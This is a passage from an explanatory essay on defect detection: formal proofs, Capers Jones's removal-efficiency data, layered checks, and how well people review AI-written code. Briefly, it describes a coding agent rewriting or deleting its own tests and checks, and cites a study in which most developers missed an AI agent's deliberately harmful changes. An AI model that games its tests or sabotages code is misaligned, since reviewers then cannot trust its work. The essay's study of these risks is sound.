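Cleanroom also requires the whole team to agree that each step is correct, so a defect gets through only if everyone wrongly accepts the same step. This protection is weaker than it sounds, because people who discuss a program together may share a misunderstanding or go along with a confident colleague.

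### Proofs that software can check

A proof checker removes most of this risk. Someone writes a specification and a proof that the program meets it, both in a formal language, and the checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. Researchers have found serious flaws in published human proofs this way, including a proof of a well-known method for keeping computers' clocks synchronised.

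The obstacle to machine-checked proofs used to be the work of writing them. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the proof of CompCert, a compiler for the C language, at three person-years and 42,000 lines. Proving the seL4 operating-system kernel correct took 20 person-years. AI models can now write many of these proofs. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that the models' tendency to make things up does little harm, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model must try again. He would prefer AI-written code with such a proof to code that people had reviewed.

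However, a proof checker can't check whether the specification is what people wanted. Suppose the restaurant never lets a later group overtake an earlier one. The repaired loop would still seat the group of 1 ahead of the group of 3, and the checker would accept a proof that the loop was correct, because the written specification allows that order. A specification can also be too weak. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that deletes every item meets it.

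A proof may also be about a model of the program instead of the program itself. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how Anthropic's Claude rewrote parts of a software kit in formal languages and produced 16 pull requests fixing defects. They consider the defects real but say the work doesn't show that the code is now correct. Their point is sound, although they work for a company that sells verification and so have an interest in people needing expert help with specifications.

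### The proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published with the company Theorem in October 2026, describes the largest of these efforts so far. Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

The project used existing fuzz tests so that it didn't have to write a new specification for each library. A fuzz test is a small program that passes huge numbers of random or altered inputs to a library to see whether anything crashes. Claude had to prove that the test program would exit normally on every input below a size limit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such tests, with inputs under 64 megabytes. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failures of any checks built into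 the program.

These proofs are too long for anyone to review by reading them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives their total length as about 180 million lines. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 900,000 hours, or about 500 working years. Claude found and fixed hundreds of defects that fuzz testing had missed. One defect, in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

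For this one type of defect, a completed proof can also establish the total number in the code, which is needed to calculate a detection rate but is normally unknown. If people had reviewed the same code before the proof, the organiser could count the crash-causing defects they missed and know that, within the proof's limits, no others remained.

The proofs don't cover functions that the fuzz tests never call, larger inputs, or programs that run several threads at once. They apply only to code compiled for RISC-V processors, and they rely on a model of how the processor and Linux behave. Most desktop computers and servers use other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a proof for a complete program on x86 processors, which are much more common but harder to model.

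A program can also give the wrong answer without crashing. An image library could turn every picture upside down, and the proof would detect this only if the fuzz test checked the picture's orientation. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that defects that break a program's implicit rules rarely cause failures of the kind automatic tools detect. To rule out these defects, someone has to write the rules down. Claude did prove a stronger result for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, by comparing it with the published standard for the format.

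### Reviewing the specification

When software checks the proof, human reviewers can concentrate on the specification, but reviewing it can still be a lot of work. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human effort in one project went into reviewing statements and definitions, which can run to a thousand lines for a single protocol. Some contained mistakes, and the company found most of them only after building a tool that made the definitions easier to review.

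People may also be worse at finding defects in specifications than in code. In the experiment with the railway requirements document, teams of three students found, on average, only 35 per cent of the planted defects. A formal specification is more precise than ordinary prose, but a reviewer who can't read the notation may find even fewer defects in it.

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified". A reviewer should therefore first ask exactly what the proof establishes, for which version of the program, and under what assumptions. Someone who knows the business can then work through a few cases by hand, such as the group of 1 behind the group of 3, and compare the answers with what the specification requires.

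Planted defects can also test the specification. The organiser can change the code to do something clearly unacceptable, such as charging a customer twice, and ask the AI model to prove the altered version correct. If the checker accepts the new proof, the specification is missing a rule. A failed attempt is less informative, because the model may not have found a proof that exists.

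## Combining reviews, static analysis and tests

Few teams can prove a whole program correct, so most combine several imperfect checks, such as reviews, static analysis and tests. Together these remove more defects than any one of them alone, but usually fewer than their separate detection rates would predict if each check missed defects independently, because some defects are hard for all of them to find.

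### Defect removal efficiency

Defect removal efficiency measures the combined effect of all the checks, as the share of known defects that a team removes before release. Known defects include those that users report in a set period after release, so the score depends heavily on the length of that period. In *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, Capers Jones, a consultant who worked on software quality at IBM in the 1970s, describes a program whose developers find 90 defects before release. Users report 2 more in the first 30 days, which gives an efficiency of 97.8 per cent. They report a total of 10 in the first 90 days, which lowers it to 90 per cent. Jones adds that 90 days usually reveal less than half of the defects that customers report in a year. At that rate, the program would score below 82 per cent after a year.

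Measured efficiency also falls as the number of users rises. Jones estimates that an ordinary business application will have 6 reported defects after three months with 10 users, 12 with 100 users and 24 with 1,000. If the developers had removed 90 defects beforehand, the efficiency would be 94, 88 or 79 per cent for the same code. *Latent Defects* (2012), an article for engineers who program devices, uses Jones's data to estimate that a single user of a 100,000-line program would run into 12 per cent of the remaining defects in the first year, while 10 million users would run into 90 per cent.

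A program can seem to have fewer defects than it does if customers are slow to start using it. DevelopSense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)*, a blog post by a testing consultant, mentions a company that counted escaped defects for six months after release. Its large corporate customers took about a year to try a new version and up to two years to install it everywhere. Most of the defect reports arrived long after the count had ended and the developers had moved to other projects.

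Until 1984, IBM counted defects reported in the first six months after a release. It then switched to 90 days because updates kept arriving before the six months were over. A team that releases every week has to trace each reported defect to the version that introduced it, or it will blame the newest version for old defects. It should also leave out invalid reports, which Jones puts at about 15 per cent of all reports.

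### Jones's figures for each step

Jones has published more figures on defect removal than almost anyone else. Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, gives these ranges for individual steps:

| Step | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Formal design inspection | 65% | 87% | 97% |
| Formal code inspection | 60% | 85% | 96% |
| Static analysis | 65% | 85% | 95% |
| Informal peer review | 35% | 50% | 60% |
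| Desk checking (rereading one's own work) | 25% | 45% | 55% |
| System testing | 27% | 42% | 55% |
| Automated unit testing | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Function testing | 33% | 40% | 55% |
| Acceptance testing | 15% | 35% | 40% |

He puts the US average for all steps together at about 85 per cent and says that only a combination of inspections, static analysis and testing gets above 95 per cent.

Jones (2012), in *Software Quality Metrics*, compares two invented projects that start with 1,000 defects each. In the first, seven kinds of testing remove 86.6 per cent of the defects and leave 134. In the second, static analysis removes 60 per cent and an inspection then removes 85 per cent of the rest, so only 60 defects reach testing and 5 remain after it. The combination removes 99.5 per cent of the defects, and Jones estimates that it costs slightly less than testing alone, $120,000 compared with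 $125,000, because there is less to test and repair.

IfSQ's *Inspection catches 70% of defects* credits Jones (1996), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, with an older, more modest claim that design and code inspections together usually remove at least 70 per cent of a product's defects. This is believable for well-run formal inspections, since Fagan reported about two thirds for the two together in systems programming and 82 per cent at Aetna. But combining the averages in the table, 87 and 85 per cent, gives an expected removal rate of 98 per cent.

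Part of the gap arises because the percentages are measured against different totals. In a more detailed example in the 2012 article, a design inspection removes 87 per cent of the design defects but only 7 per cent of the code defects, or 22 per cent of all defects present. Static analysis is also limited to certain kinds of defect. Jones describes it as efficient against many kinds of coding defect, but coding defects make up only 35 per cent of the total in his US averages. An analyser that removed 85 per cent of those, and nothing else, would remove 30 per cent of all defects.

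### Objections to the data

Jones's articles give averages without the underlying project records, so readers can't recalculate them. DevelopSense compared his talks on the state of software quality and found that every number in a table of US averages was the same in 2000 as in 2013. In another post, DevelopSense noted that Jones claimed to be adding 50 to 75 projects a month. At that rate, his collection should have grown from 12,000 projects in 2002 to at least 18,600 by 2013, but he reported 13,500.

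Some of Jones's numbers were calculated rather than measured. *Applied Software Measurement*, a Shape of Code blog review of one of his books, examined tables comparing the same telephone system written in ten programming languages. The total number of defects followed the number of lines of code so closely that the reviewer concluded Jones had calculated it from the program's length. Jones says several tables in the 2012 article came from an estimating tool he helped build.

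The examples also contain mistakes. In the 2011 article, four kinds of testing reduce 5,000 defects to 613. Jones assumes that 7 per cent of repairs introduce a new defect, but he subtracts the new defects from the total instead of adding them. With the sign corrected, about 835 defects would remain.

A spreadsheet titled *Impact of combining code/design reviews* reproduces another table that it credits to Jones. Projects with no formal method find a median of 40 per cent of their defects. Adding one of four methods (design inspection, code inspection, quality assurance or formal testing) raises this to between 45 and 60 per cent, depending on the method, and using all four raises it to 99 per cent. If each method removed the same fraction of the remaining defects with or without the others, all four together would reach only about 79 per cent. The 99 per cent figure therefore requires the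 methods to make each other far more effective. Jones says that inspections improve later testing, but by little more than 5 percentage points per stage, which is far too little to explain the difference.

Jones's defenders point out that hardly anyone has better data. Floyd (2013), in a review of *The Economics of Software Quality*, counts only two authors who are regularly cited for software measurements, and suggests that few organisations can do such research and fewer will publish it. According to *More facts and figures from Capers Jones*, Jones admits that less than 1 per cent of the necessary data exists. He has also called data of this kind "clearly biased", because few companies track defects precisely.

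His average of 50 per cent for informal review is close to the share of defects that single readers found in experiments, and his figures for testing are not far from Basili and Selby's. His 85 per cent for code inspection is well above the 54 to 70 per cent that most companies reported. A team without its own records could reasonably start from his figures for informal review and testing, but should treat his totals above 95 per cent as a model's predictions.

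### Stacking the steps

The pooling formula for reviewers, which multiplies together the shares that each one misses, also works for steps with different rates if their misses are unrelated. Suppose a review removes 50 per cent of defects, static analysis 60, unit tests 40 and system tests 70:

share left = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.036

The four steps together remove 96.4 per cent.

Now suppose that a tenth of the defects are invisible to every step, perhaps because the specification is wrong and everyone works from it. Each step still removes the same share of all defects when used alone. To remove 50 per cent of all defects, the review must therefore find 50 ÷ 90, or 56 per cent, of the visible ones. The rates for the other steps rise to 67, 44 and 78 per cent. Starting with 1,000 defects, the two cases compare as follows:

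| After | Defects left if the steps are independent | Defects left if 100 are invisible |
|---|---:|---:|
| Review | 500 | 500 |
| Static analysis | 200 | 233 |
| Unit tests | 120 | 174 |
| System tests | 36 | 116 |

The total share of defects caught before release falls from 96.4 per cent to about 88, so more than three times as many reach users. The team could not have predicted this drop from the steps' individual rates.

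The last column also shows how a late step can look less effective than it is. The unit tests remove 40 per cent of defects when used alone, but here they remove only 59 of the 233 that reach them, or 25 per cent. A manager who compared that 25 per cent with the review's 50 might wrongly conclude that the tests were badly written.

More steps of the same kind could remove at most 16 of the 116 remaining defects, because they can't detect the other 100. A new step that found half of those 100 would remove 50. Steps that look for different things can do better than the formula predicts, as specialised reviewers can.

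### What each method misses

In practice, the steps find some of the same defects. According to an analysis of industrial inspections on iSixSigma, a quality management site, teams found twice as many defects when they inspected untested code as when they inspected tested code. If the two sets of code were otherwise similar, testing had removed about half of the defects an inspection would have found. Inspecting the tested code was still worthwhile, because finding and fixing a defect by inspection cost less than half as much as by testing.

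Readers can find defects that tests almost never trigger, such as the use of the wrong point in the slope formula, which more than a million random tests had missed. In Basili and Selby's experiment, readers were best at finding defects in the connections between modules, and functional testers were best at finding wrong branches, but later experiments didn't find a reliable pattern. Tests are better at revealing that the author and the reviewer were both wrong about how something else behaves, as happened with the IBM graphics editor that a Cleanroom team verified by reading.

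Static analysers look for fixed patterns in code, such as a variable that is used before it has a value. *A Study of Static Analysis for Fault Detection in Software* (Zheng, Williams and colleagues, 2005) examined more than three million lines of C and C++ from the telecommunications company Nortel. The tools were good at finding wrong assignments and missing checks, so people could concentrate on the more complex defects in algorithms and functions. The choice of tool mattered, as one found about twice as many defects as another and four times as many as a third.

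The share of real defects that analysers can find may be much lower than Jones's 85 per cent. Zheng and colleagues cite a Japanese project in which defects that static analysis could have detected caused at most 11.8 per cent of system test failures. Once the developers used the tools regularly, that share fell to zero. The 11.8 per cent is not a detection rate for all defects, because other checks had already removed many before system testing.

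Both studies are old, and analysers have changed since. A team can test its own analyser by taking the last 50 defects it fixed, restoring the code as it was just before each fix, and running the analyser on it. The share of defects flagged at the right place is a good estimate of what the analyser would add to the team's present checks.

Whether anyone will use a static analysis tool's results depends on how many false positives it produces. Zheng and colleagues report that some tools produce as many as 50 false positives for each real defect, while FindBugs produced about one. At two minutes per warning, finding a real defect would take 1.7 hours with 50 false positives and four minutes with one. Nortel paid specialists to screen the warnings before developers saw them, which reduced the false positives to about 1 per cent, though the specialists may have discarded some real defects. While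 reading the code around the warnings, they also noticed a few logic errors that no tool had flagged.

### Ordering the steps

If the steps are independent, their order doesn't change how many defects remain, but it does change the effort required. Automatic checks should usually come first, because they are easy to repeat and people shouldn't spend time on what a tool can find. In the example above, reviewers report 500 defects if they go first, but only 200 of the remaining 400 if static analysis goes first.

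For most changes, a sensible order is:

1. Someone who knows the business checks the specification or design before anyone writes the code.
2. The compiler, the static analyser and the quick tests run on every change.
3. A person reviews what passes.
4. Slower tests cover the whole system, followed by a trial with real users.

The first run of static analysis on an old program may produce thousands of warnings, so a team adding it to one needs to start differently. Nortel's developers began with the latest released version. They had the warnings screened, then fixed the serious defects, which took two to six months. After that, they analysed only new and changed code.

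Results from one step can also guide the next. Elberzhager, Rosbach and colleagues (2013) propose using inspection results to focus testing on the parts most likely to contain defects. Zheng and colleagues found that the numbers of static analysis findings and test failures together helped identify problem modules. Focusing tests this way makes sense if defects cluster, but a module with few findings may have had a careless reviewer, so it should still get some tests.

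Every repair needs to go through the automatic checks again. Jones says that about 7 per cent of repairs introduce a new defect, rising to more than 25 per cent when a novice changes a tangled module. In one lawsuit where he was an expert witness, a vendor had needed five attempts over nine months to fix a defect in a financial program. The first four attempts failed, and each added new defects.

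When there are many steps, people at each one may rely on the others to catch defects. Basili and colleagues suspected that NASA's code readers did this. An organiser can guard against it by occasionally planting defects that the later steps are unlikely to catch.

### Finding a weak step and choosing the next one

Escaped defects are the best guide to what a team should change. For each one, the team can ask which step could have revealed it, and whether that step exists. Suppose an online shop sorts its last 40 escaped defects:

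| Cause | Defects | Step that could have revealed it |
|---|---:|---|
| The developer misread a business rule | 18 | Sales staff work through examples before coding |
| Another company's system sent unexpected data | 12 | Tests with real data from that system |
| A variable had no value, or a check was missing | 6 | Static analysis |
| The site was too slow with many customers | 4 | A test with simulated customers |

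If the shop has no analyser, buying one that catches five of the six would prevent five of these 40 defects. Having the sales staff work through examples would prevent nine, even if it revealed only half of the misread rules. The shop should also weigh the cost of each step and the harm each defect did, since two hours of downtime may matter more than nine wrong discounts.

If the team already has an analyser, the six defects in the third row suggest that its static analysis step is weak. Perhaps someone switched off the relevant warnings, or developers ignore them because there are too many false positives.

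Briand and colleagues describe rating a step only against the defects it should have caught. Suppose unit tests find 60 defects, and later steps and users find 100 more. Counting all the defects, the unit tests' detection rate is 60 ÷ 160, or 38 per cent. If tracing shows that unit tests could have revealed only 40 of the later defects, the rate is 60 ÷ 100, or 60 per cent. The first rate measures how much the unit tests contribute, and the second measures how well the developers write them. Someone not responsible for the step should decide which defects it could have caught, because people may be tempted to excuse their own work.

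When many defects escape review in one module, the cause may be the module itself rather than careless reviewers. In Qt and Chrome, Krutauz and colleagues found that modules with more changes approved only by their author also had more earlier defects, so those modules may have been prone to defects whoever reviewed them. The organiser should compare a module's defect count with its own past counts before blaming the review.

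### When one AI writes both the code and its tests

A coding agent that writes its own tests can weaken the testing step without anyone noticing. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a function for splitting a list into pages, then tests it on the first two pages of a ten-item list. Both tests pass, but the function goes wrong when the items fill every page exactly and the caller works out the last page from the total. The agent missed that case when it wrote the code, so it didn't test it either.

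The example is invented, but Zietsman cites a 2025 study that supports the same conclusion. In that study, the mistakes in AI-generated tests were very similar to one another, while people's mistakes varied much more. The tests tended to share the blind spots of the model that wrote them, so even hundreds of them are a poor check on that model's code.

An agent usually runs its tests and corrects the code until they pass, so those tests have already missed any defect that reaches the reviewer. Running them again before release will find nothing new in unchanged code. In the earlier example with independent steps, 60 of the 1,000 defects would remain. A team that counted the agent's unit tests as a further step, removing 40 per cent of those, would wrongly expect 36.

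The agent's tests can still catch defects in later changes. Zietsman warns that an agent tidying up code may delete a check that looks unnecessary, and a good test will fail when that happens. This protection disappears if the agent is also allowed to rewrite the test, so the team should require a person to approve any change to existing tests.

For new code, at least some tests should come from outside the agent. Zietsman recommends writing examples of the required behaviour before the agent starts, each with a starting situation, an action and an expected result. But the examples have to cover the right cases. Zietsman's example for the page function tests the second page of a ten-item list, which is very close to a test the agent had already passed.

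Where a test's expected results come from matters more than who writes the test. If the agent got them by running its own code, the test will pass even if the code is wrong. A reviewer with little time can pick three or four tests that involve money or dates, calculate the expected results by hand from the specification, and compare them with the ones in the tests.

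## Reviewing code written by AI

Checking the expected results helps a reviewer decide whether to trust an agent's tests, but someone still has to read the code. Few experiments have measured what share of the defects people find when they read it, so anyone planning a review has to start from the older figures. Those figures depend on conditions that may no longer hold. The author was often available to explain the code, the defects were of familiar kinds, reviewers had time to read the whole program, and they found defects often enough to stay alert.

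### What people miss in AI-written work

The experiment closest to the older ones is by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people Python programming tasks and a coding agent whose output the researchers controlled. Depending on the task, the agent's code was correct, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, or had a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily identified faulty code when a check failed, but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some made only general checks, some tried nothing that could have revealed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

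Silent defects matter most in human review because automatic checks have already caught the others. The participants were supervising an agent on their own task, whereas a colleague who sees the finished change for the first time may be more sceptical or understand it less.

A medical experiment measured how many errors reviewers catch in AI-drafted text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and did about as well with omissions as with wrong statements. Messages aren't programs, but the physicians were experts reading text in their own field, so even careful readers can miss more than half of the errors.

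Developers may do worse still with security defects that nobody has asked them to look for. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which people programmed with an AI assistant. Only two of the 14 people caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the program took a user's identity from the submitted form instead of the secure login session, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were other security concerns. Two out of 14 is close to the 12 per cent detection rate that Braz and colleagues measured when reviewers had no security instruction, although it is a share of people, not of defects.

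In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues put defects into working AI-written code for 917 programming students. The students could see which tests failed, so the results show how people repair code they know is wrong rather than whether they notice defects. *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026) found that 94 per cent of developers did not notice an AI agent's deliberately harmful changes.

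### Whether an AI label changes the review

Reviewers might read code differently just because they know an AI wrote it. Khojah and colleagues tested this with 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. All the code came from open-source projects and dated from before October 2021, so people had written it, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others.

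Eye tracking showed that participants looked at a passage for up to 60 per cent longer when it had the label, with the biggest increase in complex code. The label made no difference to the distance their eyes jumped between resting points, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness. Short jumps suggest close reading, and long ones suggest skimming.

The extra time doesn't show that reviewers found more defects. The files contained planted defects, but Khojah and colleagues didn't measure whether participants found them, and told participants that their performance wouldn't be assessed. The label also came with highlighting and the supposed prompt, which may have drawn attention regardless of what participants thought of AI.

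*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment. In late 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four short pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews. The researchers randomly varied whether a description said the author had or had not used AI, and whether the page showed the author as a junior or a very senior engineer.

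The statement about AI had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code or its author, but they rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior had written it. The result for AI may not apply everywhere, because 98 per cent of these engineers used AI to write code. Some may also have overlooked the statement, since only 28 of the 238 written remarks on reviews with the AI label mentioned AI.

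Three of the four pieces of code contained planted defects, eight in total. One piece calculates how many small boxes an order needs after using as many large ones as possible. It should return an error when there are too few small boxes, but it also returns one when there are exactly enough, and neither of its tests covers that case. Comments were optional at first, but some reviewers left none even on code with planted defects, so the researchers required later participants to make at least one.

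Butler and colleagues analysed the number of comments but not the number of defects found, so their experiment gives no detection rate despite its size. If they kept the text of the comments, someone could still calculate the rate by matching the comments to the planted defects.

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a change and accept or reject a suggested correction, which was labelled as the work of a person or an AI. Reviewers accepted wrong corrections more often when the code was complex. The study found no statistically supported effect of the label, and no good evidence that the label changed the effect of complexity.

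Smaller experiments did find that labels affect how people review code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, describe one by Tang and colleagues in which 28 students checked and repaired AI-written code. Telling them where the code came from increased some of their checking and improved some of their results. In another, by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-written. Khojah and colleagues cite research in which reviewers of supposedly automated changes looked less at the code and more at the tests. That could be harmful if the same agent wrote both.

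Labelling code as AI-written is therefore a poor substitute for making it easier to review. If a change contains a long function with many branches, asking the agent to simplify it first is probably more useful than adding a label. The experiments by Khojah, Butler and Singh varied the label but kept the code the same, so they don't show whether the defects AI systems introduce are harder to find.

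### When nobody can explain the code

In Fagan's inspections, the designer and the coder attended and could answer questions. With AI-written code, the nearest equivalent is the person who gave the AI the task, but that person may not understand the result.

In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues tested how well 69 students, researchers and professional developers understood code they had just produced. Each participant did two programming tasks, one with AI assistance and one without, and had up to 75 minutes for each. Afterwards they had up to 20 minutes to answer questions about their code, which they could look at while answering. A language model wrote the questions for each participant's code, and the study team removed the trivial and unclear ones.

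The median completeness score was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without it, but the median share of correct answers fell from 100 to 87.5 per cent with AI. After adjusting for differences such as experience and the task, the researchers estimated that using AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1 to 11.

That is a modest loss, but the loss was much larger in the task where the AI helped most, writing a set of tests from scratch. Students who did this task with AI answered 55 per cent of the questions correctly on average, compared with 93 per cent for those who did it without. Only 12 students did the task, so the true gap could be quite different. Participants in the experiment were also working on the code themselves, and someone who gives an agent a task and forwards the result an hour later may well understand less.

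Reviewers seem to expect this. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 71 per cent of practitioners said they ask the author to clarify difficult logic in human-written code, but only 50 per cent said they ask the person who prompted the AI when the code is AI-written. In *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of the 21 experienced users of coding agents surveyed were concerned about losing their understanding of their code.

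*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by Rahman and colleagues, cites research that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Most of the policies allowed AI-assisted contributions, and 74 per cent required human involvement. A person can satisfy such a requirement by pressing a button, without understanding the code.

A better test is to ask the person submitting the change to explain one difficult part and what would go wrong without it. If they can't, the reviewer should treat the code as having no author and allow extra time to work out what it does. The original prompt can help, and 14 of the 32 reviewers in the eye-tracking experiment used it, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. But a prompt describes what someone wanted, usually without explaining why the agent chose a particular solution.

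Being unable to question the code's author affects some older figures more than others. Basili and Selby's readers couldn't question the authors either, so their detection rates already reflect this difficulty, while Fagan's rates don't.

### Defects that look plausible

AI-written code shares some kinds of defect with human code and has others of its own, according to earlier studies that *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) summarises. A reviewer's experience with the mistakes people make is therefore still useful, but it doesn't cover every kind of defect in AI-written code.

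Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that the defects are also harder to see, because a language model produces likely sequences of text, so its code tends to look right even when it is wrong. He adds that programmers working without AI have to understand unfamiliar code before they can change it, whereas a reviewer can approve an AI's change while wrongly believing they understand it.

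This claim is believable, but it rests on psychology and how the models work rather than on measurements of detection. People also try to write code that looks right. An experimenter could test the claim by mixing an agent's real defects with defects recorded from human programmers, in code of similar style and difficulty, and comparing how many of each kind reviewers find.

Of the 158 respondents who told Rahman and colleagues that AI-written changes are harder to approve, 29 per cent mentioned code that is plausible but wrong, and 41 per cent mentioned the AI's lack of knowledge about the project or the business. Defects caused by that lack of knowledge often depend on something outside the changed lines, which made them harder for Dunsmore's students to find. If an agent makes more of its mistakes this way, the older averages will overstate what reviewers find, even when they read as carefully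 as before.

### When defects are rare

The short programs in the older experiments contained many defects, but an agent's change that has already passed its tests may have none in several hundred lines.

People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In the image-sorting experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), the share of targets people missed rose as the targets became rarer. In one experiment, people missed more than half of the targets when only 10 per cent of the images were targets. They also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare, so they had become less willing to report a target.

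Combining several people's judgements didn't reduce the misses at that level, which is what we would expect from a majority vote. If each of three people independently misses 55 per cent of the targets, the majority will miss 57 per cent. In code review, one reviewer's report is normally enough for the author to look into a problem. By that rule, the three would miss only 17 per cent. Additional reviewers can therefore help with rare defects, as long as the team doesn't settle findings by a vote. The real gain will probably be smaller, because reviewers may all miss the same inconspicuous defects.

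Sorting an image takes far less work than understanding a program, so the size of the effect may not carry over to code, but the habit behind it probably does. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom had examined the AI's work carefully at first and stopped once it seemed reliable. This is partly sensible, since checking work that is nearly always right wastes time, but a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully may miss the rare error.

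Suppose one in 20 of an agent's changes contains a defect, and a reviewer handles five changes a day. The reviewer will see a defective change about every four working days and, with a detection rate of 50 per cent, will find a defect about every eight. If the detection rate then falls to 25 per cent, people might not notice for months, because a fortnight without finding a defect could also mean that the agent introduced few defects.

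Planting defects makes such a fall visible much sooner. Planting a defect in every tenth change would roughly triple the number of defective changes in this example, which might also make the reviewer more alert. If so, the measured detection rate would be somewhat higher than the rate in weeks without planted defects. To estimate the difference, an organiser can vary how often they plant defects and see how much the detection rate changes.

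### What reviewers say and what the records show

All of this applies only if somebody reads the code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61 per cent had no recorded review, 23 per cent had been reviewed only by AI tools, and people had taken part in reviewing the other 16 per cent.

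In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare pull requests written by agents and by humans, people took part in reviewing 30.1 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 30.8 per cent of the humans'. The low overall figure therefore seems to have more to do with the projects than with who wrote the code.

About a quarter of people's comments on the agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, for example to fix a failed check, compared with less than 2 per cent of their comments on human-written changes. Excluding these and similar commands to other automated tools, people wrote about 43 comments for every 100 pull requests by agents, and 74 for every 100 by humans. These counts still include short approvals such as "lgtm".

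These records can't show how carefully anyone read the changes. A maintainer may have studied a change and approved it without comment. The researchers also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and the agents' changes may have needed less discussion.

Practitioners say they review AI-written code more strictly than human-written code. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61 per cent said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. When they couldn't verify part of a change in the time available, 44 per cent said they would block an AI-written change and 19 per cent a human-written one. They also said they relied less on tests when the code was AI-written. For that code, 55 per cent said they were most often satisfied by reasoning through the critical cases themselves, and 24 per cent by tests that cover the risky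 behaviour. For human-written code, the figures were 29 and 41 per cent.

The survey and the GitHub records could both be accurate. The respondents had enough experience with reviews to answer questions about them, whereas the records include projects that may have no regular reviewers. But people's descriptions of their own habits are weak evidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, describes a different shortcut, in which developers treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. Developers who do this miss silent defects.

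A team can find out which description fits its reviewers by asking them to record, for each AI-written change, one critical case they worked through and the result they expected. This takes a minute or two after doing the reasoning and is hard to do convincingly without it.

### Choosing a baseline from the older figures

None of the older figures applies directly to AI-written code, but several are useful if the organiser knows whether they are likely to be too high or too low.

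| Older detection rate | Where it is still useful | Likely error for AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| 46–60%, single readers in experiments | A careful reviewer with a short change and a clear specification | Too high if defects are rare or depend on distant code |
| 54–70%, formal inspections at most companies | A prepared team that includes someone who understands the code | Much too high for one person approving a change |
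| 52–53%, programmers reviewing their own code at 200 lines an hour or slower | Estimating the benefit of slowing down | Too high, because the reviewer didn't write the code and a compiler has already checked it |
| 12%, security defects when nobody mentioned security | A general request to "review this" | Unclear, because it comes from only two defects |
| 1–9%, developers reviewing large changes, many after a full day's work | A hurried review of a large change | Possibly too low for simple defects |

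The figures from single readers are the best starting point, because those readers also had no author to ask. Most of the differences between their conditions and those of reviewing AI-written code make the figures too high. The agent's tests have probably removed many of the easier defects, the remaining ones are rarer, and a reviewer with a queue of changes has less time for each. Other differences could make the figures too low. An agent can supply the comments that Basili and Selby's readers lacked, and can answer questions about its code. If the code is simpler than a person's, the findings on complexity suggest that reviewers will accept fewer wrong changes.

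A team can reasonably plan on a careful review of a short change finding at most 50 per cent of the defects. For an everyday approval, 25 per cent is more prudent until the team has measured its own rate. The 25 per cent figure is a judgement based mainly on the physicians' results and on how little the developers found in large changes. Extra reviewers will add less than usual if they all rely on the same tests or the same explanation from the agent.

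These rates apply only to changes that someone reads. If people review 30 per cent of an agent's changes and find half the defects in those, they find 15 per cent of all its defects, assuming the defects are spread evenly. At a detection rate of 25 per cent, they find 7.5 per cent. A team should record which changes a person has read, and multiply that share by its detection rate before deciding how far to rely on its reviews.

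## Adding an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer can read every change, including those no person reviews. In a 2026 test on open-source code, the best AI reviewer identified 72 per cent of the known defects. People reviewing alone averaged 46 to 60 per cent in the older experiments, though on very different code. How much an AI adds to a human review depends on whether the AI and the person miss different defects and on which of them reviews first.

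### Who reads first

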